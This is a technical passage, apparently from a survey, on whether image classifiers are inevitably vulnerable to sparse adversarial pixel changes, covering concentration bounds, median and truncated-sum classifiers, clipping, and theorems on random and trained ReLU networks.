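An image with independent pixels looks like television static, perhaps laid over a fixed blurred picture. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and distant ones often belong to the same object or background. Such dependence between pixels can eliminate concentration. For example, if all 784 coordinates are copies of a single coin toss, only two inputs are possible, and they differ in every coordinate.

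In a thought experiment that shows the effect in a more realistic case, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that this increases the number of coordinates but doesn't change the best achievable L2 robustness relative to the size of the image. Networks trained in the ordinary way were nevertheless easier to fool on the larger images, and the researchers attributed this to weak training.

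A similar construction works for sparse attacks. It replaces each pixel of a digit with a 9-by-9 block of copies, and the classifier takes the median of each block before applying the original rule. An attacker must change at least 41 of the 81 copies to alter one median. If the original digit needed 11 changes, the enlarged one needs at least 451. If the number of changes grew with the square root of n, it would be only 99.

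Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of coordinates. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 in L2 distance, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, since digits cluster near simple shapes and have a very high density U, while photographs are more spread out. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the limits depend on the data, the attacker and the distance.

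Real images may even occupy a surface with no volume, which makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to every pixel, so that the data fill some volume, and then attacking the noisy images. The noise may be harmless in L2 distance, but in Hamming distance it changes every coordinate. The result would therefore apply to sparse attacks on noisy images, not on the originals.

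Another way to defend the argument is to assume that a smooth generator turns independent random numbers into realistic images. Diochnos and colleagues mention this possibility but acknowledge that their theorems do not cover image distributions. This approach is difficult to apply to sparse attacks because changing one of the generator's inputs may alter every pixel of the image.

### Measurements on real image data

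Researchers have also tried to measure how concentrated image data are by searching for a set that contains a given share of the images but has few others nearby. A classifier that erred only on this set would be robust, so each such set puts an upper limit on the vulnerability that concentration can guarantee in every classifier with that error rate.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such sets in L-infinity and L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, with each value allowed to change by 8/255, they found a set containing 5.9% of the test images, with 18.1% of the images in or near it. For a fairer comparison with an adversarially trained network whose ordinary error was 12.7%, they then looked for larger sets and found one with 29.2% of the images in or near it. Under attack, the network misclassified 53.0% of images. On MNIST the gap was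 much smaller, with 8.3% for the set and 10.7% for the network.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better sets by using half-spaces, the regions on one side of a hyperplane. Their CIFAR-10 set grew from 5.2% of images to only 6.3% under the same L-infinity limit. Their MNIST set grew from 1.25% to 1.75% with changes of up to 0.3. They concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these data.

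Neither group measured the concentration of natural images in Hamming distance, and their results do not transfer to that distance. Prescott and colleagues inadvertently show why. For independent, normally distributed coordinates, the half-space that is hardest to enter by small changes to all coordinates depends on just one of them, for example all inputs whose first coordinate is below −2. An attacker can enter this set by changing only that coordinate. A set can therefore be extremely robust in L-infinity distance and as fragile as possible in Hamming distance.

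Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these measurements ignore labels. The search may select a set of images far from any class boundary, which every sensible classifier would get right, whereas real classifiers tend to err on images whose labels people dispute. They used several human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and allowed only sets whose labels were disputed about as much as those of the images that leading networks get wrong. The estimated limits on robustness were then much lower, again in L-infinity and L2 distance. This restores part of the pessimistic case, though it now depends heavily on ambiguous images, whereas the earlier theorems relied on concentration.

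*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still treats the theoretical question as unsettled. It observes that if most of the data fit into a tiny fraction of the input space, the assumptions behind the impossibility theorems fail, but robustness also requires the classes to be well separated.

### People as a robust classifier

If someone recolours 20 pixels in a photograph of a horse, people still see a horse. Human labelling is therefore a classifier that withstands a few changed pixels on most photographs, so a claim that every possible classifier is vulnerable to changes in so few pixels must be false.

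The same observation counts against the assumption that pixels are independent. If a tenth of all images showed ships, and the 3,072 coordinates of an image were independent, 99% of images would be within 144 coordinate changes of an image that people label as a ship. It is hard to believe that so few changes could turn a typical photograph of a horse into an image that people label as a ship.

How much the human example refutes depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions, which require the classifier's answer on the altered input to differ from its answer on the original, from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the altered input. They use the third, under which a classifier that always agrees with the truth has no adversarial examples. If human labelling defines the truth, their theorem therefore does not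 apply to it. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues uses the second definition and does apply to human labelling, so the stability of human judgement is evidence that photographs violate that theorem's density assumption.

The definitions can give very different counts. Suppose inputs are 100 random bits, the true answer is "yes" when the first 30 bits are all 1, and a classifier answers "yes" only when all 100 are. A typical input has about 50 zeros, and both answers are "no". An attacker must flip all of those zeros to change the classifier's answer, but only the 15 or so among the first 30 bits to make the classifier wrong, because the true answer is then "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

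People's answers can change too. Removing a few dozen pixels from a handwritten 7 can turn it into a 1, which takes fewer changes than the 85 in the concentration bound for digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 40 people labelled MNIST digits, half of which had been altered by sparse or L-infinity attacks designed to change the human label. The L-infinity attack changed the label in 21% of cases when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and in 37% when the limit was 0.4.

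Even if a robust labelling exists, training may not be able to find it. Prescott and colleagues build their hypothetical robust classifier from the true labels and leave open whether any learning method could produce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient algorithm can find one if it learns only from statistical averages over the data, as a broad class of algorithms does.

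## The case that sparse vulnerability can be avoided

People can still recognise an image after a few pixels are recoloured, but nobody can write down how they do it. A short calculation proves that some simple classifiers have the same kind of robustness. They are accurate on suitable data and withstand changes to dozens of coordinates, even when the new values can be any numbers. Some are ReLU networks, the kind that the conjecture of Shamir and colleagues covers.

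### Limiting the influence of each coordinate

Suppose that changing one coordinate, to any value, can lower a classifier's margin by at most b. An input with margin g then still has a margin of at least g − kb after k changes. It therefore keeps its label under any attack, known or unknown, that changes fewer than g/b coordinates.

A linear classifier has no such b when input values are unlimited, because an attacker can change any coordinate with nonzero weight enough to outweigh all the others. Restricting values to a valid range gives the classifier such a b. In the earlier example with a margin of 2 and b = 0.05, the bound guarantees safety against any 39 changes, and the attacker needed 41.

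A network can also impose the limit itself. The function ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) − 1 equals t when t is between −1 and 1, −1 when t is lower, and 1 when t is higher. If a network applies this function to each of 101 inputs and classifies by the sign of the sum, changing one input moves the sum by at most 2. When 80 inputs are at least 1 and the other 21 are at most −1, the sum is 59, so changing any 29 inputs leaves the answer the same. According to the geometric argument, about three changes should be enough to change the answer when there are two classes.

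### The median

A classifier that outputs the sign of the median of its inputs is just as hard to fool. The median of 101 numbers is the 51st in order of size. If 80 inputs are positive and 21 are negative, an attacker needs 51 negative inputs to make the median negative, so they have to flip 30 of the positive ones. Extreme values don't help, because an input of minus one billion counts no more than an input of −1.

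The median classifier can also be very accurate. Suppose each of the 101 coordinates has the sign of the true class with probability 80%, independently of the others. The classifier is then wrong on fewer than one in a billion inputs. If an attacker may change any 20 coordinates, it is still right on about 99% of inputs.

The median is continuous and piecewise linear. While the order of the inputs stays the same, the median equals one particular input. When two inputs change places, they are equal at that moment, so the median doesn't jump.

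ReLU units can compute it exactly, because

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)
min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

A single unit can therefore order two numbers, and repeatedly ordering neighbours sorts a whole list. With the inputs 3, −1 and 2, ordering the first pair gives −1, 3, 2, and then ordering the last pair gives −1, 2, 3. A final comparison of the first pair changes nothing, so the median is the middle value, 2. Sorting 101 inputs this way takes 5,050 comparisons, plus some units that carry values from layer to layer.

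The enlarged digits from the previous section provide a counterexample with ten classes. If an ordinary digit network receives the median of each 9-by-9 block, every image it classifies correctly remains correctly classified after any 40 coordinates change, far more than the predicted 11. The combined network is piecewise linear and as accurate as the original.

The exemption that Shamir and colleagues made for median filters is needed because their algorithm encounters singular matrices. Discontinuity cannot be the reason, since the median is continuous. In the two-class example, the only score is the median. The input that currently holds the median has a local effect of 1, and the other 100 inputs have none. If the attacker chooses three of those 100, the matrix contains only zeros and is therefore singular. If the attacker includes the input that holds the median, lowering it reduces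 the score only until it reaches the next input down, which then becomes the median. A network of medians thus satisfies every condition in the conjecture except the assumption that singular matrices practically never occur.

A defender of the conjecture could reply that the counterexample relies on exact zeros, which small errors in the weights could remove. Suppose these errors add a millionth of every input to the output, and the median is 0.5. Lowering a single coordinate by a million would then flip the sign. With unlimited input values, the counterexample therefore refutes a claim about every piecewise linear network, but not a claim about almost every one. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, changing one coordinate can shift the output by at most two millionths through these errors, so the network keeps almost all of its protection.

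### Discarding extreme terms

The median treats all inputs alike, which wastes information if some are more reliable than others. Statisticians often compromise by weighting the inputs, discarding the most extreme weighted values and adding up the rest. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) analyses how well this method can perform against sparse attacks.

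They studied two equally common classes. Every coordinate is a fixed mean plus normally distributed noise, and the means of one class are the negatives of the other's. Without an attacker, the best possible classifier is linear, and they chose the scale so that this classifier errs on 15.9% of inputs. An attacker who can change one coordinate without limit can make it misclassify any input.

Their alternative is the truncated inner product. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, sorts the products, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are

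0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1

The full sum is 2.0. With k = 1, the classifier drops 0.6 and −0.1, which leaves a truncated sum of 1.5. If an attacker changes the 0.5 to −1,000, the full sum falls to −998.5, but the truncated sum falls only to 0.9 because the classifier now drops −1,000 and 0.6. With 101 equally weighted inputs and k = 50, the truncated sum is the median.

Delgosha and colleagues prove that after k changes, the truncated sum differs from the original full sum by at most 8k times the size of the largest original product. This limit doesn't depend on the attacker's new values. A direct count lowers the 8k to 2k. Changing k terms moves every remaining term by at most k places in the sorted order, so the worst an attacker can do is remove the 2k largest products from the sum. In the example, removing 0.6 and 0.5 from 2.0 gives the 0.9 above.

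They also state that any piecewise linear classifier "completely fails" against sparse attacks, and cite the 2019 paper for this. Their own classifier is a counterexample. The truncated sum adds up the same terms as long as the order of the products stays the same, and it doesn't jump when two products change places, so it is continuous and piecewise linear. The sorting method above builds it from ReLU units.

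Truncation alone is not always enough, because a classifier can depend too heavily on one very informative coordinate. In one example with n coordinates, the first has a mean of n^(−1/3) and the others have means of about n^(−1/2). When n is a million, these means are 0.01 and about 0.001. Ignoring constants, a classifier that keeps the first coordinate can then neutralise attacks of up to roughly 100 changes, or n^(1/3), while one that discards it can neutralise roughly 1,000, or n^(1/2). Discarding it barely reduces accuracy, because the other coordinates together hold almost all the information. The full method, FilTrun, therefore filters out some coordinates before it truncates.

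### The threshold near the square root of the dimension

When all coordinates are equally informative, the result has a sharp threshold. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than √(n/log n), the truncated classifier's error approaches 15.9% as n grows, the same as with no attacker. If the budget is √n·log n or more, no classifier does better than guessing in the limit.

To prove the upper limit, Delgosha and colleagues describe an attack that removes information about the label. The attacker keeps every coordinate whose sign already points to the wrong class. If the sign points to the right class, the attacker keeps the coordinate with a probability equal to its likelihood under the wrong class divided by its likelihood under the right one, and otherwise replaces it with a random number. The altered coordinates then have the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can use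 them to tell the classes apart.

Since each coordinate carries very little information, the attacker seldom needs to replace it. On average, the attacker must replace about 0.8√n coordinates, which is 44 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The extra factor of log n in the theorem covers cases where the attacker happens to need more changes than average. The coordinates are independent within each class, so the concentration theorems in the previous section also apply. They imply that no classifier can withstand more than about √n changes, and a suitable classifier can withstand almost that many.

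Other distributions have no sharp threshold. In one, the information is spread evenly over groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more coordinates, and the lowest achievable error rises steadily with the budget, reaching about 24% when the budget is of order n^(1/4) and 50% at √n. The classifier must discard coordinates that it needs for ordinary accuracy to withstand larger attacks.

FilTrun is provably asymptotically optimal for independent coordinates. Apart from logarithmic factors, no classifier tolerates more changed inputs at the same error rate. For correlated coordinates, the upper and lower bounds do not match. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the threshold of roughly √n changed inputs to noise that need not be normally distributed.

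These theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they guarantee little at the size of real images. With equally informative coordinates and n = 3,072, the proven upper bound on the truncated classifier's error is 81% for a single changed coordinate, which is worse than guessing. The classifier's actual error is lower than this bound, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

### Truncated neural networks

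On real data nobody knows the class means, so the best weights have to be learned through training. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) adds truncation to neural networks and uses adversarial training to set the weights. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes this training as a proxy for optimising the weights directly.

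The MNIST network has five fully connected layers. Each unit in the first layer drops the 10 largest and 10 smallest of its 784 weighted inputs before adding up the rest. The later layers are unchanged. For CIFAR-10, truncation is applied before the first layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network. The paper calls this step heuristic.

During training, they generated new adversarial images every 25 passes through the data. They used Sparse-RS, an attack that searches at random for a set of pixels and new values that fool the network. The attack could change up to 10 pixels and make up to 300 tries, or queries, per image. They tested the trained networks with up to 5,000 queries. By default, changed pixels could take values far outside the valid range, which in effect removed the limit on values.

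| Adversarially trained network | No attack | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, without truncation | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, with truncation | 98.7% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, without truncation | 87.7% | 39.7% | not reported | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with truncation | 87.3% | 67.8% | not reported | 53.1% |

Adding truncation to adversarial training barely reduced ordinary accuracy. An ordinarily trained network reached 99.3% on MNIST and about 91% on CIFAR-10, and the full defence lowered accuracy by roughly half a percentage point on MNIST and four points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, truncation without adversarial training also helped, but attacks that changed 13 or more pixels defeated it completely.

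Beliaev and colleagues also used the Pointwise Attack. It adds random black and white pixels until the network errs, then restores as many of them as it can while the error persists. They ran it once within the valid range and once with a range 100 times wider. The table gives the median number of changed pixels in the adversarial examples it found:

| Network | Valid range | Range 100 times wider |
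|---|---|---|
| MNIST, without truncation | 13 | 1 |
| MNIST, with truncation | 21 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, without truncation | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, with truncation | 17 | 11 |

The pattern on MNIST fits the theory. Without truncation, one pixel with a huge value can outweigh all the others, so the wider range reduces the median from 13 pixels to 1. Truncation makes this effect much smaller. But a network can block such values more simply by first clipping every pixel to the valid range. For images, the results for the valid range are therefore the better measure of what truncation adds. In that range, truncation raised the median from 13 to 21 pixels on MNIST and from 3 to 17 on CIFAR-10.

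The two attacks give different estimates of how robust the networks are. On the truncated MNIST network, the Pointwise Attack needed a median of 17 pixels with the wider range, while Sparse-RS fooled the network on about 41% of images with 8. Sparse-RS was still improving when it stopped. At 8 pixels, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 85.9% after 300 queries to 73.2% after 1,000 and 58.8% after 5,000. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-10 were 70.7%, 61.3% and 53.1%. A longer search would probably lower accuracy further.

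Neither attack uses gradients, and the tests predate the gradient-guided attacks that Zhong and Liu published in 2024, so the numbers are not comparable with results for sparse-AutoAttack (sAA).

These networks don't refute the prediction of 11 changes for ten classes either. Changing 11 pixels can overwhelm a unit that drops 10 terms at each end, because the eleventh extreme term may remain in the sum. With 21 changed pixels, at least 11 of the altered terms must have the same sign, so huge values remain in every unit that gives those pixels any weight. A network that drops more terms would raise these thresholds, but it would also discard more of the image. Even when at most 10 pixels change, truncation only limits how far each first-layer unit can move, which doesn't guarantee that the later layers will keep the same answer.

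### Classes that lie far apart

Whether any robust classifier can exist depends on how the data are distributed. For L2 distance, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class places most of its probability in a very small part of the input space. They also proved that one does exist if every class does so and these parts are far enough from each other. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* extends both results to Hamming distance.

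The construction starts with a set of inputs for each class that contains all but a share δ of the class. It assumes that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2k changes of another class's set. The classifier gives each class's label to every input within k changes of that class's set, unless the input is also within k changes of another class's set. The remaining inputs can have any label.

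If an input belongs to its own class's set and is more than 2k changes from every other set, then after k changes it is still within k changes of its own set. It is also more than k changes from every other set, since otherwise the original would have been within 2k. The classifier therefore still labels it correctly. It can fail only on inputs that are outside their own set or within 2k changes of another, so its error under attack is at most δ + γ. By the same principle, an error-correcting code can repair k errors if any two valid messages differ in at least 2k + 1 places.

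Suppose every pixel of a 784-pixel image lies between 0.9 and 1 in one class and between 0 and 0.1 in the other. The two classes differ in all 784 pixels, so a classifier that picks the nearer class is still correct after any 391 pixels are changed. The impossibility theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples here, because each class has a density of 10^784.

The proof that a robust classifier exists uses the distance between the sets, not their volume. In Hamming distance, separation is also necessary. If a classifier keeps one label within k changes of x and another label within k changes of y, then x and y must differ in more than 2k coordinates. Otherwise, some input would be within k changes of both and need both labels. Whether a robust classifier exists therefore depends on whether the classes are far enough apart, which the theorem doesn't establish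 for photographs.

The condition on volume is weak for small attacks. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* shows that if a classifier withstands k changed coordinates with error at most δ, at least 1 − δ of some class must lie in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−k²/n). Changing twenty colour pixels changes up to 60 coordinates, and for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) the exponential factor is then 0.31. Photographs surely occupy far less than 31% of the space of all possible pixel values, so the condition does not rule out robustness to attacks of that size.

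Pal and colleagues point out that their theorem gives no general method for building the classifier, and so is compatible with results showing that robust classifiers can be hard to compute. The later work derives a practical classifier, Box-NN, from the same idea, but Box-NN proved difficult to train on datasets more complicated than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

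### Accuracy on natural images

One could object that these constructions are artificial, since the median brightness of a photograph doesn't distinguish a horse from a ship, and photographs don't contain 81 copies of every pixel. The constructions show that not every piecewise linear network is vulnerable, but every network that is accurate on photographs might still be.

Even this claim is too strong if pixels must take valid values. Each number in a stored image usually has 256 possible values, so there are finitely many possible images of a given size. A ReLU network with enough units can reproduce any labelling of a finite set of points exactly. Some ReLU network therefore labels every possible CIFAR-10 image as people would, including every image with 20 altered pixels. This network is accurate on photographs, and changes to valid pixel values fool it only when they would also fool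 people.

This argument shows only that such a network exists mathematically. There are 256^3,072 possible images, and a network that stored a label for each would be far too large to build. The argument also doesn't cover pixel values that no image can contain, which the 2019 analysis allows. The truncated CIFAR-10 network is a much more modest example, but people have trained it on photographs. It kept an accuracy of 87% on unaltered images, and the attacks tried on it had to change considerably more pixels than they did without truncation.

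The model of Delgosha and colleagues also suggests why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. Without an attacker, the most accurate classifier in their model is linear, and changing one coordinate by an unlimited amount can defeat it. When all coordinates are equally informative and there are enough of them, a truncated classifier is almost as accurate and far more robust. Training that rewards only accuracy on unaltered inputs doesn't favour the truncated classifier.

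## Whether the geometric argument holds for valid inputs and trained weights

The median and the truncated sum show that the 2019 prediction fails for some piecewise linear networks. It could still hold for the networks people train, on the inputs those networks receive in practice. To show that it does, Shamir and colleagues would have to extend their argument from input values of any size to valid ones, and from weights that behave like random draws to trained weights.

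### One coordinate without limits

If input values are unlimited, an attacker can often succeed by changing a single coordinate, without an algorithm that follows a path of scores. Suppose the attacker keeps raising one coordinate of an image and holds the rest fixed. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so eventually none of them switches on or off again. Beyond that point, each class's score changes linearly, and the score with the greatest slope eventually becomes the highest, however far behind it started.

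Suppose the raised coordinate has the value t, and after the last switch the score for class 7 is 12 + 0.5t and the score for class 3 is 2 + 0.8t. Class 3 overtakes class 7 once t exceeds 33.3, which is far outside the range of a pixel that must stay between 0 and 1.

These final slopes do not depend on the image. When t is huge, the other pixels and the constants inside the network contribute almost nothing by comparison, so only the weights matter. Pushing a given pixel far enough in a given direction therefore gives every image the same label, apart from ties. A digit image has 784 pixels, and an attacker can push each one up or down, so there are 1,568 directions. If any two of them lead to different classes, every image has an untargeted adversarial example that changes only one pixel.

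For a targeted attack, the attacker can push several coordinates at once. This works if the network, with its constants removed, assigns the target class to some input that is zero outside those coordinates. With 11 free coordinates, such an input seems likely to exist for most networks, and the argument doesn't depend on reflections or sinkholes.

So m + 1 is probably too high an estimate when input values are unlimited. This fits the tests by Beliaev and colleagues, in which one pixel with a huge value was typically enough to fool an MNIST network without truncation. But the argument relies on values outside the valid range for images.

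### Clipping the inputs

Clipping every pixel to the valid range removes this weakness and takes two ReLU units per input:

clip(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

The limiting function from the previous section, with 0 and 1 as its limits, can be placed in front of an existing network without changing its answers on valid images. The combined network has the same number of classes and is still piecewise linear, so the 2019 conjecture applies to it.

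The path-following algorithm, however, can fail on the clipped network. Once a pixel leaves the valid range, the network no longer responds to further changes in it, so that pixel's column in the local matrix contains only zeros. A pixel that starts at 0.4, for instance, has an effect for the first 0.6 of a rise and none after that. If the attacker has chosen m pixels, the matrix becomes singular as soon as one of them leaves the range. With m + 1 pixels, the algorithm can still work after one leaves the range, but not after two.

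Clipping also makes claims (a) and (b) equivalent. Suppose an attacker fools the clipped network by giving k pixels arbitrary values. Clipping those values produces a valid image with the same scores that still differs from the original in at most k pixels. A proof that covered every piecewise linear network with unlimited values would therefore cover valid values too, because it would apply to the clipped network.

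Clipping has no trained weights, so the objection to the median, that it relies on exact zeros that random weights never produce, does not apply to clipping. A computer clips values by comparing numbers, and an ordinary image file cannot store a value outside the range.

### How many valid changes a linear score withstands

For a linear score, the minimum count under claim (b) has an exact formula. Suppose the margin over one rival class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with weight w_i on pixel x_i. The most an attacker can lower the margin by changing only that pixel is

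- w_i · x_i if the weight is positive, by setting the pixel to 0
- |w_i| · (1 − x_i) if the weight is negative, by setting the pixel to 1

The effect of a pixel is the most that a valid change to it alone can lower the margin. In a linear score the effects add up, so the best k changes lower the margin by the sum of the k largest effects. The minimum number of changes is the smallest k for which this sum exceeds the margin. If there are several rival classes, the attacker does the calculation for each and picks the one that needs the fewest changes.

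The table compares three scores with 100 pixels each. In every case the effects add up to 20, but the influence is spread differently.

| Effects of the 100 pixels | Changes needed, margin 5 | Changes needed, margin 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 0.2 | 26 | 51 |
| 10 of 1.1 and 90 of 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 of 10.1 and 99 of 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With two classes, m + 1 is 3 in all six cases. Adding 98 classes with very low scores would raise m + 1 to 101 without changing any entry. The count depends on the margin and on how evenly the influence is spread. Adding classes matters only because it adds rivals.

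For linear scores, the formula also shows how many more coordinates an attacker must change if each may move less, a question that Shamir and colleagues left open. If every pixel can move only half as far, its effect on the score halves, and the evenly spread score with margin 5 needs 51 changes instead of 26.

Daniely and Schacham use a similar example against the 2019 result. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, no weight exceeds 1/√n in size, and the score is at least 1. To bring the score to zero, an attacker who changes only k coordinates must move at least one of them by √n/k or more. For a digit image, √n is 28, so an attacker who changes 11 coordinates must move at least one by 2.5 or more, but the valid range is only 2 wide. Within that range, each change lowers the score by at most 1/14, so 14 changes can bring a score of 1 to zero but not below it.

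Pixels can interact in a ReLU network, which makes the formula inexact. Suppose the margin contains the term −10·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and both pixels are 0. Setting only one pixel to 1 has no effect, but setting both lowers the margin by 10. An attacker who ranks pixels by their separate effects would miss this pair. Such interactions help explain why Barceló and colleagues found that the question is easy for linear models, where sorting the effects is enough, but NP-complete for ReLU networks.

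Adversarial training can change both the margin and the spread of influence, so it could raise the minimum number of changed inputs even if the conjecture is true.

### Regions where too few units are active

The other gap concerns the weights. Shamir and colleagues treat singular matrices as practically impossible. That is right for a matrix whose entries vary freely, but the local matrix of a deep network is a product of several matrices, and inactive units restrict what that product can be.

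In a network with one hidden layer, the first-layer weights turn a change in the input into changes at the hidden units. The inactive units pass nothing on, and the last-layer weights combine the changes at the active units into score changes. If only six hidden units are active, the score changes within that region depend on only six numbers, so ten scores cannot change independently. Every 10-by-10 matrix the attacker could choose in that region is therefore singular, whatever the weights are, and a slight change to the weights leaves the same six units active. In a deeper network, one layer with fewer than m active units is enough to have the same effect.

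How often it happens depends on the width of the layers. With symmetric random weights and no constants, each unit in the first layer is active on a given image with probability one half. The chance that fewer than ten units are active is then practically zero in a layer of 256 units, but 41% in a layer of 20. These probabilities may not hold once the algorithm has moved far from the original image, since its path depends on the weights, or in trained networks, where far fewer units may be active.

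The proof by Daniely and Schacham addresses the same danger for L2 distance. They show that in a random network at least two fifths of the units in each layer are clearly active on a typical input. A short move switches off only a few of these, so more than a fifth remain active throughout the neighbourhood, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. This holds up to a distance of about √(ln n) from an input of length √n. The 2019 algorithm does not limit L2 distance and may move much further, so this part of the proof does not apply to it.

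The rank objection counts more clearly against the algorithm than against attacks in general. Copying all ten scores of another input requires full rank, but an attacker can lower the margin as long as it changes with at least one of the chosen coordinates. With six active units, it normally does. An attacker has no local direction to follow only in regions where the margin is flat.

The argument that the route has finite length also does not fully rule out soft failures, in which the algorithm runs forever. It applies only to the basic version, which has m free coordinates and can get stuck at a boundary. The improved version avoids that problem, but its extra coordinate lets the input move in a direction that leaves all the scores unchanged. Random choices could carry the input a long way in that direction, and the argument sets no limit on how far. No proof rules out sinkholes for either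 version.

### Theorems about random networks

Since 2019, researchers have proved that several kinds of random network are vulnerable, and all the proofs concern L2 distance. The theorems by Daniely and Schacham and by Bartlett and colleagues cover fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues published *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) between those two papers, and their proof explains most clearly why the attack works.

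They scale inputs to length √n and study networks with one hidden layer and one output. On a typical input, the output and the gradient both have size about 1. They prove that the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √n, so a step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that opposes the output's sign, flips that sign. For ReLU units, the theorem covers hidden layers with somewhat more than n units, up to about exp(n^0.24). With ReLU units, the attacker also doesn't need the gradient at the input, because one fixed direction works for different inputs.

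Image classifiers are usually convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the theory to such networks without restricting their width, but it did not show how to find the adversarial examples, and the distance it guarantees is larger than necessary. For networks of fixed depth whose layers do not widen too quickly, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%. The step's length is of the same order as in fully connected networks, which is essentially the shortest possible. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it.

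None of this settles the case where only a few inputs change, because a gradient step changes every coordinate. For a digit scaled to length 28, a step of length 1 changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.04, which is the largest possible change in Hamming distance because every pixel is different.

Two linear scores can flip at the same L2 distance but require different numbers of changed inputs. For example, two scores that each have a value of 1 and a gradient of length 1 both flip after a step of L2 length just over 1. The first has a weight of 1/28 on each of 784 coordinates, and the second has a weight of 1 on a single coordinate. If all coordinates start at −1 or 1 and must stay between −1 and 1, an attacker needs to change 15 coordinates to flip the first score and one to flip the second.

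Because random networks are nearly linear, we can roughly estimate how many changes a sparse attack needs. Suppose each entry of the gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n, the coordinates are again at −1 or 1, and the output is 1. The formula for linear scores then gives about 6 changes for a digit, 10 for a CIFAR-10 image and 50 for a 224-by-224 photograph. The number grows roughly as √n divided by a slowly growing factor, whereas m + 1 stays at 3 for two classes. The estimate ignores small departures from linearity, which could matter because a few large changes cover more L2 distance than one gradient step. But it suggests that untrained networks are vulnerable to sparse changes within the valid range, and that the number of changes needed depends on the size of the input.

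### A theorem about trained networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, object that trained networks "are clearly not random". (This is Ohad Shamir, not the Adi Shamir of the 2019 paper.) They prove a result, again for L2 distance, about two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

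Their training set consists of N inputs of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to each other. They first construct a robust network that classifies every training input correctly and whose labels an attacker can flip only by moving an input a distance proportional to √n. They then prove that training does not find this network. If training classifies all the examples correctly, it converges to a network that can be fooled by changes of length about √(n/N), whatever the network's width and initial weights. Adding a single vector to the inputs of one class and subtracting it from those of the other flips the label of every training example. This vector depends only on the data, so it works against every network that such training could produce.

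The reason is a preference for small weights. As training goes on, the direction of the weights approaches one that meets the standard optimality conditions for a minimisation problem: use the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 in favour of its class. Vardi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple data set. With n = 784, it has 784 training inputs, each with one coordinate at 28 and zeros elsewhere, and half of them belong to each class. Two possible networks have one hidden unit per coordinate t:

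- a robust one, with units ReLU(t/14 − 1)
- a fragile one, with units ReLU(t/28)

Both networks add the units of one class and subtract those of the other, and both give every training input the correct score of 1 or −1. The fragile network has smaller weights and no constants, so it is better by the criterion used in training. But its units respond to any value above zero, so an attacker can move the score from 1 to −1 by raising all 392 coordinates of the opposite class by 1/7, a change of length 2.8. In the robust network, a unit outputs zero until its coordinate passes 14, and an attacker needs a change of length at least 14.

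The two networks are equally fragile in Hamming distance, which counts changed coordinates, so the difference that the theorem explains disappears. Any two training inputs differ in only two coordinates. Setting one coordinate to 0 and another to 28 therefore turns an input of one class into an input of the other, and every network that classifies the training set correctly must change its output. Whether ordinary training also tends to produce networks that are fragile to sparse changes remains an open question.

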